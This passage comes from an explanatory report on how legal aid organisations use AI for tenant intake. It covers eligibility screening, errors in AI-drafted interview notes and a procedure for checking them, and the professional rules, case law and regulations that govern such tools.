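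Mid-Missouri Legal Services also seems to use AI only for sorting. Legal Services Corporation describes the 2026 project as the "use of AI for simple classification in online intake". Accounts of the conference session differ on whether the software also checks eligibility. Paladin reports that it does. Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Mid Missouri Legal Services uses AI to classify online intake* (2026), reports that applicants are told the AI will not affect eligibility decisions. The Corporation's wording fits the second account better, but it would be worth checking with Mid-Missouri before copying the project.

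In both accounts, applicants can correct the label the AI suggests. This is a good safeguard against mistakes the applicant can see, such as an eviction for unpaid rent labelled "debt". It wouldn't help with a wrong decision on eligibility, because applicants don't know the organisation's priorities.

### The San Bernardino prototype

The students who built the prototype for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino tried to make wrong denials impossible by having the tool send any close call to staff. One test applicant had an income slightly above the limit and a disability that might qualify them for an exception. The tool noted the income problem and passed the case to staff without rejecting it.

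Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that the tool agreed with a law student or attorney on eligibility in about 90% of 16 invented cases, and that it never turned away an eligible applicant. The second result is largely due to the design, because the students had instructed the tool not to make final decisions. The sample is also small. Even if all 16 applicants had been eligible, finding no wrong denials would be consistent with a true wrong-denial rate of up to 21%.

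The prototype also had faults in what it asked and recorded. Early versions did not ask whether the tenant had received court papers until the students changed the instructions. When a tenant had both an eviction case and mould, the tool reported the eviction but left out the mould, which might have given the tenant a claim against the landlord. It sometimes asked for a court date the tenant had already given. A tenant who gives up because of extra questions gets no help, just like one wrongly turned away, and the organisation may never count them as someone it refused. The lab recommends watching for groups who drop out more often, such as people with limited English.

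Simulated interviews took five to ten minutes, while a typical phone intake takes about 15. Real applicants would probably type more slowly than the students and volunteers who tested the tool.

### Why a wrong denial is worse than a wrong acceptance

When a tool wrongly accepts an applicant, staff will usually discover the mistake in the full interview that follows. The organisation loses perhaps half an hour. The applicant loses time too, which can be serious if they have a court date coming up, but the interviewer can at least refer them elsewhere.

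Staff may never review a wrong denial. The tenant goes to court alone or moves out, and staff never learn that they should have helped. This also distorts what the organisation knows about its tool, because staff will complain about ineligible people in their queue but won't hear from the people the tool wrongly refused. Whoever maintains the tool will therefore be under pressure to make it stricter.

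The difference in harm determines how sure a tool would have to be before it could deny someone on its own. If a wrong denial does k times as much harm as a wrong acceptance, denying is the better choice only when:

chance that the applicant qualifies < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Suppose wrongly denying someone help is 50 times as bad as spending half an hour of staff time on someone who doesn't qualify. That ratio seems modest, since a person wrongly denied help may lose their home. The tool should then deny only people with less than a 2% chance of qualifying. The Missouri result doesn't show that the tool meets this standard, because its upper limit of 25% is far above 2%. An organisation would need to check about 150 denials and find no mistakes to be reasonably confident that fewer than 2% were wrong.

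US rules already provide for mistaken denials. Programmes with LSC funding must have a simple procedure for reviewing complaints from people they refuse, according to the eCFR, the US government's unofficial online version of federal regulations. Applicants must get adequate notice of how to complain and a chance to speak to the executive director or someone the director names, according to FindLaw's *Complaints by applicants about denial of legal assistance*. A tenant who reads "you probably don't qualify" on a screen and closes the page may never receive that notice, because no one has formally refused them.

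A person should confirm every denial, whether or not a law on automated decisions requires it. The Stanford Legal Design Lab suggests that organisations review at least a sample of rejected intakes. This would show roughly how often the tool's denials are wrong, but tenants wrongly refused outside the sample would still get no help.

### What confirming every denial costs

Screening applicants takes considerable work because legal aid organisations refuse so many people. Glover (2025) reports in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* that those in Boston turn away over 60% of requests. Many of the people refused qualify for help, but the organisation has no one to take their case. A tool that applies the organisation's priorities will also make some of those refusals.

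A service with 18,000 applicants a year, about as many as call Virginia's hotline, might use a tool that recommends denying half of them. If a paralegal needs three minutes to read each case, confirming the 9,000 denials would take 450 hours a year, or about 50 hours for each of the nine people who staff the Virginia line. Interviewing those applicants for 25 minutes each would take 3,750 hours, so the organisation would still save most of the time it hoped to.

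If 5% of the denials were wrong and the paralegals caught all of them, they would find one eligible applicant per hour of reading. At 1%, finding one would take five hours, which still seems a good use of a paralegal's time when the applicant may be facing eviction. The paralegals won't catch every error, though, especially if they see only the tool's summary. They need to read the applicant's own words and the rule the tool relied on, and to call the applicant when the denial depends on information the tool didn't collect, such as the size of a deposit.

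Calls with applicants are hard to arrange. Citizen Portal's summary describes long callback lists at Mid-Missouri, where five people handle intake, and many applicants who didn't pick up. *The Legal Services Corporation Awards Technology Grant to Mid-Missouri Legal Services* describes a $103,113 grant to add automated scheduling. Applicants are more likely to answer a call if they chose the time, and the same system could book a short call before any denial becomes final.

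The delay also harms applicants. A quick, correct "no" is useful to someone who would otherwise spend two hours on hold, and waiting a day for a person to confirm it uses up a third of a three-day notice. Most of this harm is avoidable. The tool can immediately give every applicant the court's number and a list of other places to get help, and state that a person will make the decision and by when. Staff can read the cases with court papers first. If they can't confirm a denial within a working day, the tool should put the applicant in the queue for an interview. Some ineligible people will then take up interview time, but that does less harm than leaving an eligible tenant without help.

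## Checking AI-written intake notes

The paralegal who confirms a denial and the lawyer who later takes the case both usually start from the intake note. Software now drafts some of these notes from a recording of the interview. Virginia Legal Aid Society's voice intake system enters callers' answers directly into its case-management software and adds a summary, according to Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based AI intake after $900,000 gift*, a machine-written account of a panel discussion. Health and Social Care Alliance Scotland's *Empowering Citizens Advice Advisers with AI Technology* describes a similar tool that the company Wyser is developing for Citizens Advice offices in Scotland. The tool transcribes the interview, summarises it, assigns an advice code and fills in the case record for the adviser to review.

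Errors in intake notes are harder to detect than errors in legal answers. Anyone can check an answer about notice periods against the statute, but only the tenant and the interviewer know what the tenant said. The next person to open the file wasn't on the call, and the tenant may never see the note.

Errors also spread from the note to other documents. A wrong date for court papers can pass into the office calendar, a letter to the landlord and a court form, and each copy makes the date look better established. If the tenant later gives the right date, they may seem to have changed their story. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* raises a similar concern about medicine, where AI tools select and reword what patients say and later clinicians base decisions on the result.

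### Consent to recording

Before the recording starts, the interviewer should tell the tenant that software will record the call and draft a note, and that they can refuse and still get help. The interviewer should also explain who will keep the recording, for how long, and whether the software supplier can use it. Recording laws vary, but these points are worth covering everywhere.

A recording captures much more than an interviewer would write down, such as a passing remark about a relative's immigration status. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, warns that AI notetakers turn everything people say into data that could reach the wrong people. This happened at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, in 2024, when an unapproved tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the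 notes to current and former staff, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

People seem to care a lot about whether someone checks the note. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to these tools in social care in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. In a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Meers described an experiment in which carers in England each read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third also used the tool but didn't mention a check, and its ratings fell sharply on almost every measure of fairness. The checked AI version was rated higher than handwritten notes on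 some measures, including transparency, but lower on privacy. An interviewer who asks for consent should therefore say who will check the note, and the organisation has to make sure that person does.

Recording can also change what people say. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, that some children disliked having a recording device in the room because of earlier police interviews. A tenant who has dealt with the police or immigration officials may feel the same. If a tenant refuses to be recorded, the interviewer can take notes by hand and read them back.

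### From speech to transcript

The software first turns the recording into text. The usual measure of how well it does this is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Kingston Council in London found that its tool's transcripts were more than 96% accurate, according to the Local Government Association's *Using AI in Adult Social Care administration*. A 20-minute interview at 150 words a minute contains 3,000 words, so if that figure counts words, up to 120 of them could be wrong. Most such errors are harmless, but dropping "not" from "I did not agree to leave" reverses the meaning and, by that measure, counts the same as dropping an "um".

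Some mishearings are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, in which clinicians at a Dutch-language clinic describe their own use of AI, reports that software transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun".

A wrong number is much harder to notice when it is plausible. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a tool that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, and in another the tool recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

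Speech recognition can also invent whole sentences. Much of the research concerns Whisper, an open model from OpenAI that many other products build on. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from people with aphasia, a language disorder, and from comparison speakers.

About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, and tenants also pause when they are upset or looking for a letter.

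Whisper invents text far more often when a clip contains no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that certain phrases recur, so software can delete many of them afterwards. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version invented text in 40.3% of clips in that research. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on their own test clips and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. The difference between the two studies suggests that the rate depends heavily on the sounds tested, so neither 40.3% nor 86.9% predicts how often a tenant interview will contain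 invented text. Suppliers can reduce the problem, so an organisation should ask its supplier whether it has done so.

Accuracy also varies with the speaker. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites an older US study of five commercial systems, in which the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews research from the Pacific Northwest that found the fewest errors for white speakers' English and more for African American, Yakama and Chicano English. Newer systems probably make fewer errors overall, but a good average can still hide a poor result for one group. *TRIDENT* reports that the standard large Whisper model had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, and that a smaller version still had a rate of 30% after extra training on Patois. When a tenant has an accent or language the tool handles badly, or switches between two languages,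 the interviewer should replay much more of the recording or write the note by hand.

### From transcript to note

A language model then selects parts of the transcript for the note and rewords them. It can make mistakes even if the transcript is perfect. For instance, the San Bernardino intake prototype recorded a tenant's eviction case but left out their mould problem. No legal aid organisation appears to have published an error rate for AI-written intake notes, and the closest figures come from debt advice in the UK.

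The Money Advice Trust, the charity behind National Debtline, used AI to draft the letters that confirm what an adviser told a client. The model worked from call transcripts and client records. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports two pilots, each with 20 advisers, who answered the same questions about each letter:

| Adviser's finding | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
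|---|---|---|
| Repeated the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Left out something the adviser expected | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Included something it shouldn't have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Had inaccurate or confusing wording | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Had none of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Refining the model reduced unwanted content but not omissions. Even in the second pilot, about 70 letters misreported the advice. Advisers rated 92.7% of letters as ready to send or fixable within two to three minutes, and 7.3% as unusable. If those ratings come from the second pilot, as they seem to, at least 11% of letters got the advice wrong but still counted as usable. Counting them as usable is reasonable only if someone who knows what the adviser said corrects them. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, writes that people must always review the output, but according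 to the charity's slides, the level of human oversight is undecided. The charity has not yet tested whether clients do better with the new letters.

Councils in England are starting to use similar tools with people who are homeless or about to be. *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), from the UK government's housing ministry (MHCLG), describes a three-month test with nine councils of software that drafts housing plans from assessment interviews. It gives no accuracy figures. The ministry is also building a transcription tool for housing officers, and promises in *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) that an officer will review any AI-written text before it enters a case record.

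Social workers' experience shows what can go wrong with AI-written notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute conducted 39 interviews in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription. One described a draft that reported suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned. Others found the wrong people's names, or remarks about pets and the weather where the record should have described parents' distressing arguments. A researcher from the institute told CELCIS that the interviewees were confident they caught such errors in their own records, but some thought they had seen them in colleagues' work. These interviews can't show how often errors occur.

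Medicine has better data, though doctors' notes differ from intake notes and most of the tools tested are now old. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a California health system rated 356 AI drafts from their own appointments in 2024. Of these, 18% left something out, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. About one draft in 19 had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, much as an intake note might confuse a landlord with a tenant. Another dropped the condition from an instruction and just said "take for one month".

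The Auditor General of Ontario examined tests of 20 AI note-taking products that the province had approved for doctors. Each supplier ran the same two simulated consultations through its product. Twelve products recorded the wrong drug, 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one consultation, and nine invented information. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses. The equivalent error in an intake note would be "no disability" when the interviewer never asked, whereas a blank would at least prompt the next person to ask.

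### A faulty note, line by line

In this invented example, a tenant in California calls a legal aid organisation on March 17. The left column gives her words in order, and the middle column gives the AI-written note.

| What the tenant said | What the note says | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "My landlord is Ray Keane." | Landlord: Ray King | Misheard name, so staff check for conflicts of interest against the wrong person |
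| "He says I owe $615 for February." | Landlord claims $650 for February | Misheard sum |
| "I don't owe it. I paid him in cash." | Tenant accepts that she owes the rent | Denial recorded as an admission |
| "A man handed me court papers on the fifth." | Tenant received court papers on March 15 | Misheard date, so the deadline looks later than it is |
| *Long pause while she looks for the papers* | Tenant has agreed to move out by March 31 | Invented statement |
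| "He told me he'd change the locks on Sunday." | Tenant plans to change the locks on Sunday | Landlord and tenant confused, which hides the threat |
| "I use an oxygen machine at night." | *Nothing* | Possible disability left out |
| "I think I told him about the mould in January." | Tenant reported the mould in January | Uncertain statement made firm |

The tenant disputes that she owes rent, may be locked out within days and has less time to respond to the court than this note suggests. A busy lawyer could miss this because the note describes a tenant who owes rent, has agreed to leave and faces no emergency.

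Comparing the note with the transcript would show that the note leaves out the oxygen machine and mixes up who plans to change the locks. It wouldn't reveal the wrong name, sum or date if speech recognition caused them, because the transcript would contain the same mistakes. To catch those, someone has to listen to the recording or ask the tenant.

### A procedure for checking the note

The person who conducted the interview should do the checking, because they can remember the call as well as replay it.

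1. **Read the key facts back before the call ends.** Many tenants don't pick up when staff call back. The interviewer should ask "When did you get the papers?" again, because a worried caller may simply agree to "So that was the fifteenth?" If the tenant has the papers, they can read out the dates or send a photo.
2. **Review the draft the same day.** Before opening it, the interviewer writes down the facts that matter most. This helps to catch omissions, since nothing in a draft points to what is missing.
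3. **Check the critical details against the recording.** These are dates, money, the names and roles of the parties, threats and other safety concerns, disabilities, and deadlines. Links from each line of the note to the matching moment in the recording make this much faster.
4. **Restore any doubt the tenant expressed.** "Tenant thinks she reported the mould in January" is more useful than a firm date that turns out to be wrong. Anything that could be an admission should appear in the tenant's own words.
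5. **Record the corrections and sign the note.** The interviewer also corrects any letter, form or calendar entry that already uses the wrong fact. If the recording doesn't settle a point, the note marks it as unconfirmed until someone has asked the tenant.

No study appears to have tested this whole procedure. The same-day review is realistic, since the California doctors typically rated their drafts about four hours after the appointment. The Auditor General of Ontario recommends that note-taking software require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Signing off doesn't prove that anyone read the note carefully, and people who get used to good drafts may check them less. The record of corrections is more informative, because it can show, for example, that the tool often mistranscribes dates given by Spanish-speaking callers.

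The procedure works only if the recording still exists. Deleting it immediately protects the tenant's privacy but leaves the interviewer with only their memory and the read-back to check the note against. A sensible compromise is to keep the recording until the interviewer has signed the note, unless the organisation has to keep it longer.

When a voice agent conducts the intake, no staff member has heard the call, so the note should carry a clear "unchecked" label. The first person to handle the case should listen to the critical parts of the recording and confirm them with the tenant before making any decision.

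### Whether the time saved survives the checking

Staff who use these tools often report large time savings. More than 400 people in 22 English councils piloted Minute, a UK government transcription tool. Some said it halved their note-taking time, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. The Ministry of Justice reports a 75% cut in note-taking time in a probation pilot. Neither account makes clear how much checking time its figure includes.

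Studies that measured doctors' time have generally found smaller savings. In a group of 3,442 physicians described in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per appointment, but non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the tool may have saved only about 12 seconds. In emergency departments, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of about 73 seconds per patient. A simulation study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the appointment to 11.2%, but appointments were not significantly shorter when the time spent reviewing and editing the draft was included.

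Whether a tool saves a legal aid organisation time depends mostly on how much of the recording staff replay. Suppose a paralegal needs 10 minutes to write up a 25-minute interview by hand. With a tool, they might spend two minutes reading the draft, three replaying the critical details and one making corrections, which saves four minutes. Over 18,000 calls a year, that is 1,200 hours. If they replay the whole interview, each call takes 18 minutes longer than it would by hand. These figures leave out the read-back, which handwritten notes also need.

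*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that social workers vary just as widely, with some spending a few minutes checking a draft and others spending hours. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that employers should protect the time saved so that staff can use it for review. She adds that AI drafts may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. The same could be true of intake notes, and an organisation could find out by checking samples of AI-written and paralegal-written notes against recordings. Until then, it shouldn't raise the number of calls each paralegal must take, because the easiest way to meet a higher target is to skip the replay.

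## What professional rules and the law require

The duty to check an AI tool's output comes mostly from older rules about how lawyers must work, which usually let the lawyer judge how much checking to do. No law written for AI tools appears to require a paralegal to replay the recording of an intake call.

In most US states, the highest court adopts rules of professional conduct, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose their licence. Bar associations publish ethics opinions that interpret these rules. An opinion usually has no legal force, but a lawyer who ignores one will struggle to argue later that their conduct was reasonable. Non-lawyers, including most companies that sell chatbots, are subject to other laws, which cover who may give legal advice, negligence and misleading advertising.

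### How much a US lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules, which the states have adopted with their own changes. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and can't do before relying on it. The duty of supervision requires managers to have a clear AI policy and to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the work of staff and outside suppliers meets the lawyers' own obligations. Johnson reads the opinion to mean that lawyers remain responsible for their advice, whether it came from a colleague, a search engine or an AI.

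Neither duty requires a fixed amount of review. Under Opinion 512, the right amount depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This amounts to supervising the system instead of checking every output. The opinion doesn't set the size of the smaller set, which affects how confident the lawyer can be in the other summaries. A lawyer who finds no mistakes in 50 summaries can be reasonably confident only that fewer than about 6% are wrong.

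The Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025), an ethics opinion, also makes the scope of review depend on the tool and the task. But other passages are stricter, requiring lawyers to verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all AI research and to ensure that information from an AI is accurate before they communicate it to others. Lawyers also shouldn't fully delegate legal advice to the software.

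The Alaska Bar Association advises lawyers to review AI work wherever they would have to review a paralegal's, which helps reconcile these passages. A supervising attorney doesn't listen to every call that an experienced paralegal takes, but does read a court document before signing it. On this reading, a helpline paralegal may use an AI draft without a lawyer's approval, as long as the paralegal is competent to judge it and a lawyer supervises the service. A lawyer who cites a case or statute from the tool in a letter or court document has to check it every time.

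Neither opinion deals directly with a chatbot that answers tenants before anyone has read the answer. Alaska's opinion probably doesn't rule one out, although its sentence about accuracy would if taken literally. The opinion is about lawyers using AI in legal practice, and a tool that gives only general information has no clients. The organisation's lawyers would still have to supervise the tool reasonably, by approving its sources and testing it. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1 (2024) comes closest, since it covers chatbots that law firms use to deal with potential clients. The lawyer is responsible if the chatbot misleads someone, and the chatbot must disclose that it is a program and not a lawyer or a member of staff.

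### Keeping tenants' information confidential

US lawyers must protect what clients tell them, and they owe much the same duty to applicants they turn away. The main worry with AI is that a "self-learning" tool stores what people type and may later reveal it to someone else. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool, and a standard clause in an engagement letter isn't enough. The Alaska Bar Association lets lawyers either get that consent or make the information fully anonymous. They must also read the supplier's policies on keeping, sharing and learning from data.

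HANA's ban on personal data satisfies this duty on a helpline, but intake staff need the tenant's and landlord's names to check for conflicts of interest, and the address to confirm that the tenant lives in the right area. An intake tool therefore needs a closed system, which keeps information inside the organisation's own protected databases, or at least a contract that forbids the supplier to reuse that information.

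The Alaska Bar Association warns that information can leak even inside a closed system. For example, a legal aid organisation might keep a lawyer away from a tenant's file because the lawyer represented the landlord in an earlier job. If that lawyer and the colleagues handling the tenant's case share a tool that draws on earlier conversations, it could show the lawyer what the tenant said.

A tenant who uses a chatbot alone has less protection. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman without a lawyer hand over her ChatGPT material, treating it as her own preparation for the case. Most tenants in eviction court are closer to the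 Michigan woman's situation, but two early rulings don't settle the matter. A public tool should warn tenants not to type in anything they wouldn't want the landlord to read.

### Unauthorised practice of law

US states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and many make it a crime to do so. Definitions of practising law vary, but they usually include applying the law to a particular person's situation. This is why legal aid organisations and courts describe their public chatbots as sources of legal information. Lawyers are also forbidden to help someone else practise without a licence.

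The distinction worked fairly well for books. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because it was addressed to the general public. Software that responds to each user is harder to classify. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law in California because the program chose which property the user should claim as exempt from creditors.

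A chatbot can move from legal information to legal advice in a few sentences. Telling a tenant that California landlords have 21 days to return a deposit after a tenant leaves is plainly information, while recommending that the tenant sue for twice the deposit because this landlord acted in bad faith is advice. An answer such as "You moved out on March 1, so your landlord's deadline is March 22" falls between the two. It applies a rule to one person's facts, but only by adding 21 days to a date, and tenants who can't do that reliably need the answer most. Few states have clear rules on such answers, so a cautious operator will state the 21-day rule and leave the tenant to work out the date.

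Some states exempt software that meets certain conditions. Texas exempts legal software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. North Carolina exempts websites that generate legal documents from a consumer's answers if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed each blank template. North Carolina's law is one of the few in the US that specify what the lawyer must check, and it does not require review of each finished document. Neither exemption was written for conversational AI, and a chatbot that writes new text for every user has no template to review.

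In England and Wales, under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may carry out a short list of "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation or speaking for a client in court. Anyone may give ordinary advice on housing law, although immigration advice needs separate authorisation. A charity could therefore let a public chatbot give a tenant a personal recommendation without breaking a licensing rule, but the charity would still be answerable if the recommendation was careless.

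The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover small debts. It may not suggest case law, it needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors are accountable for its work. Its co-founder, a solicitor, said at the launch that he was checking every output but planned to move to checking samples. The regulator has thus accepted a firm whose lawyers plan to supervise the system without checking every output, though its work is narrower than advising tenants.

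### Lawsuits and reforms in 2025 and 2026

The most important recent ruling on unauthorised practice of law concerned human advisers, not software. Upsolve, a US non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to advise New Yorkers on answering debt collection lawsuits. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from prosecuting them, ruling that the advice was protected speech. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that the state's ban on unauthorised practice restricts speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a test and sent the case back. New York can therefore defend the ban by showing that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The provider of a legal aid chatbot might also argue that its advice is protected speech, but a court would first have to decide whose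 speech a chatbot's answer is.

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. It says ChatGPT helped its opponent in an earlier case, the self-represented litigant who had cited "Carr v. Gateway", try to reopen a dispute she had settled. If that claim succeeded against a general chatbot, it would be easier to bring against a tool designed for legal problems. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, S7263, would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give, even if the operator had notified users that they were dealing with software.

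Reforms that loosen the rule have mostly helped human advisers. In 2024, South Carolina's Supreme Court approved a pilot in which trained NAACP volunteers give limited advice to tenants facing eviction. Utah's Supreme Court has gone further. Since 2020, its "sandbox" has let approved providers offer services the ordinary rules forbid, as long as they report data on harm to consumers.

People who want a looser rule point out that most tenants in eviction court have no lawyer, so a ban meant to protect them from bad advice often leaves them with no advice. The ban also discourages legal aid organisations with approved sources and staff lawyers from letting their AI tools tell a tenant what to do about a three-day notice, while a general chatbot will do so. A tenant who wants a direct answer then goes to the less careful tool.

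Those who would keep the rule reply that tenants can't judge legal advice before they rely on it, and may lose a home before they discover it was wrong. A lawyer must keep clients' secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and answer to a disciplinary body, and often carries insurance, whereas a chatbot's operator may do none of these things. A less obvious risk is that landlords could use the same tools to file more eviction cases, and they can more easily afford good tools.

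The disagreement depends largely on what help tenants would have without the tools, and on how often the tools are wrong. The case for reform is stronger where few tenants have lawyers, but the error rate of public tools is still unknown. Providers' reports of harm would supply some of the missing evidence, so an exemption like Utah's seems better than one like Texas's, which requires only a disclaimer.

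### Ayinde v Haringey

English lawyers have a clearer instruction on AI research than US lawyers do, and it came from a homelessness case. Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, asked the High Court to review Haringey council's failure to give him temporary accommodation. Haringey Law Centre represented him and instructed a barrister, who drafted a legal argument citing five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers couldn't find the cases and asked for copies, the law centre provided none and described the problem as minor citation errors.

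In spring 2025 a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs, and cut £7,000 from the costs the council had to pay Ayinde's side. In June 2025 the Divisional Court, a panel of senior judges, considered the lawyers' conduct alongside a commercial case that also involved false citations. The barrister denied using AI to draft the argument. The court concluded that she had either included false cases deliberately or used AI despite her denial, but did not decide which. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. It held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior.

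Under the ruling, lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty, so the law centre couldn't simply trust its barrister. The court also held that guidance alone is not enough. Those who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply, and the court will ask in later cases whether they did.

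This requires checking every piece of research, even if the tool has done well on a sample. It binds lawyers, so it doesn't directly cover most advisers at Citizens Advice or the council's housing officers. An advice charity would be wise to adopt the same rule for anything that goes to a court, because a false citation damages the tenant's case no matter who wrote it. At a law centre, the check takes a few minutes per case on the National Archives' free website.

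### Liability for a chatbot's mistakes

An organisation can't escape responsibility for a chatbot's statement by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the correct rule, that Air Canada would not give the reduction after travel. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

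The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care over it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The link did not protect the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

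The decision is from a small-claims tribunal and binds no court, even in British Columbia. A legal aid organisation would still be taking a risk if it relied on the argument that it owes a lesser duty to someone who pays nothing, or that a prominent warning made it unreasonable to rely on the answer. An organisation that invites frightened tenants to ask about deadlines can expect them to act on the reply, and losing a home is far more serious than losing an air fare.

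In the US, regulators have so far concentrated on what companies promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal services. The final order, announced in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming, without adequate evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

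The FTC Act generally doesn't cover genuine charities, but it does cover the companies that sell them software. A legal aid organisation can use the order when it buys a tool. If a supplier claims that the tool's answers are as good as an attorney's, the organisation should ask to see the tests and who graded them. State consumer laws may reach further than the FTC does, so the organisation should also have evidence for whatever it tells tenants about the tool's accuracy.

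### Rules on screening applicants

US organisations that receive federal money from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) must make reasonable inquiry into an applicant's income and assets, and must look further if they have substantial reason to doubt the answers. They must also have a complaints procedure for people they refuse. These regulations apply whether a person or a program asks the questions. LSC doesn't appear to have a binding rule that a person must review each AI recommendation, so having a person confirm every denial is good practice for these organisations, not a federal requirement. The Alaska Bar Association warns about bias when lawyers use AI to screen potential clients, because some models have been trained on material written when discrimination was legal.

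The EU's AI Act sets much heavier duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. For the uses listed in its Annex III, an amendment has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legal aid screening may be on the list, depending mainly on who does it. One entry covers tools that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this includes a private organisation when an authority outsources that task to it.

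An independent charity that applies its own priorities to its own cases therefore seems to fall outside this entry. A state legal aid board, or a charity that decides applications for one, may fall within it if legal aid counts as essential public assistance, which is still uncertain. The Commission's examples include healthcare, social security and housing support but not legal aid, though the list is only illustrative. The Law Society of Ireland said in 2024, before the draft guidelines appeared, that an AI system helping to decide who qualifies for legal aid would be high-risk. That seems the safer assumption for a public scheme. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

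Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk category. In one of the European Commission's examples, software that recommends whether someone should get unemployment benefit is high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision. Software that only directs an application to the right office is exempt. A tool that transcribes and summarises an interview is also exempt if the case handler took part and can check the summary. A voice agent that interviews the applicant without the case handler would be hard to exempt on that basis, and a tool that profiles people can't be exempt.

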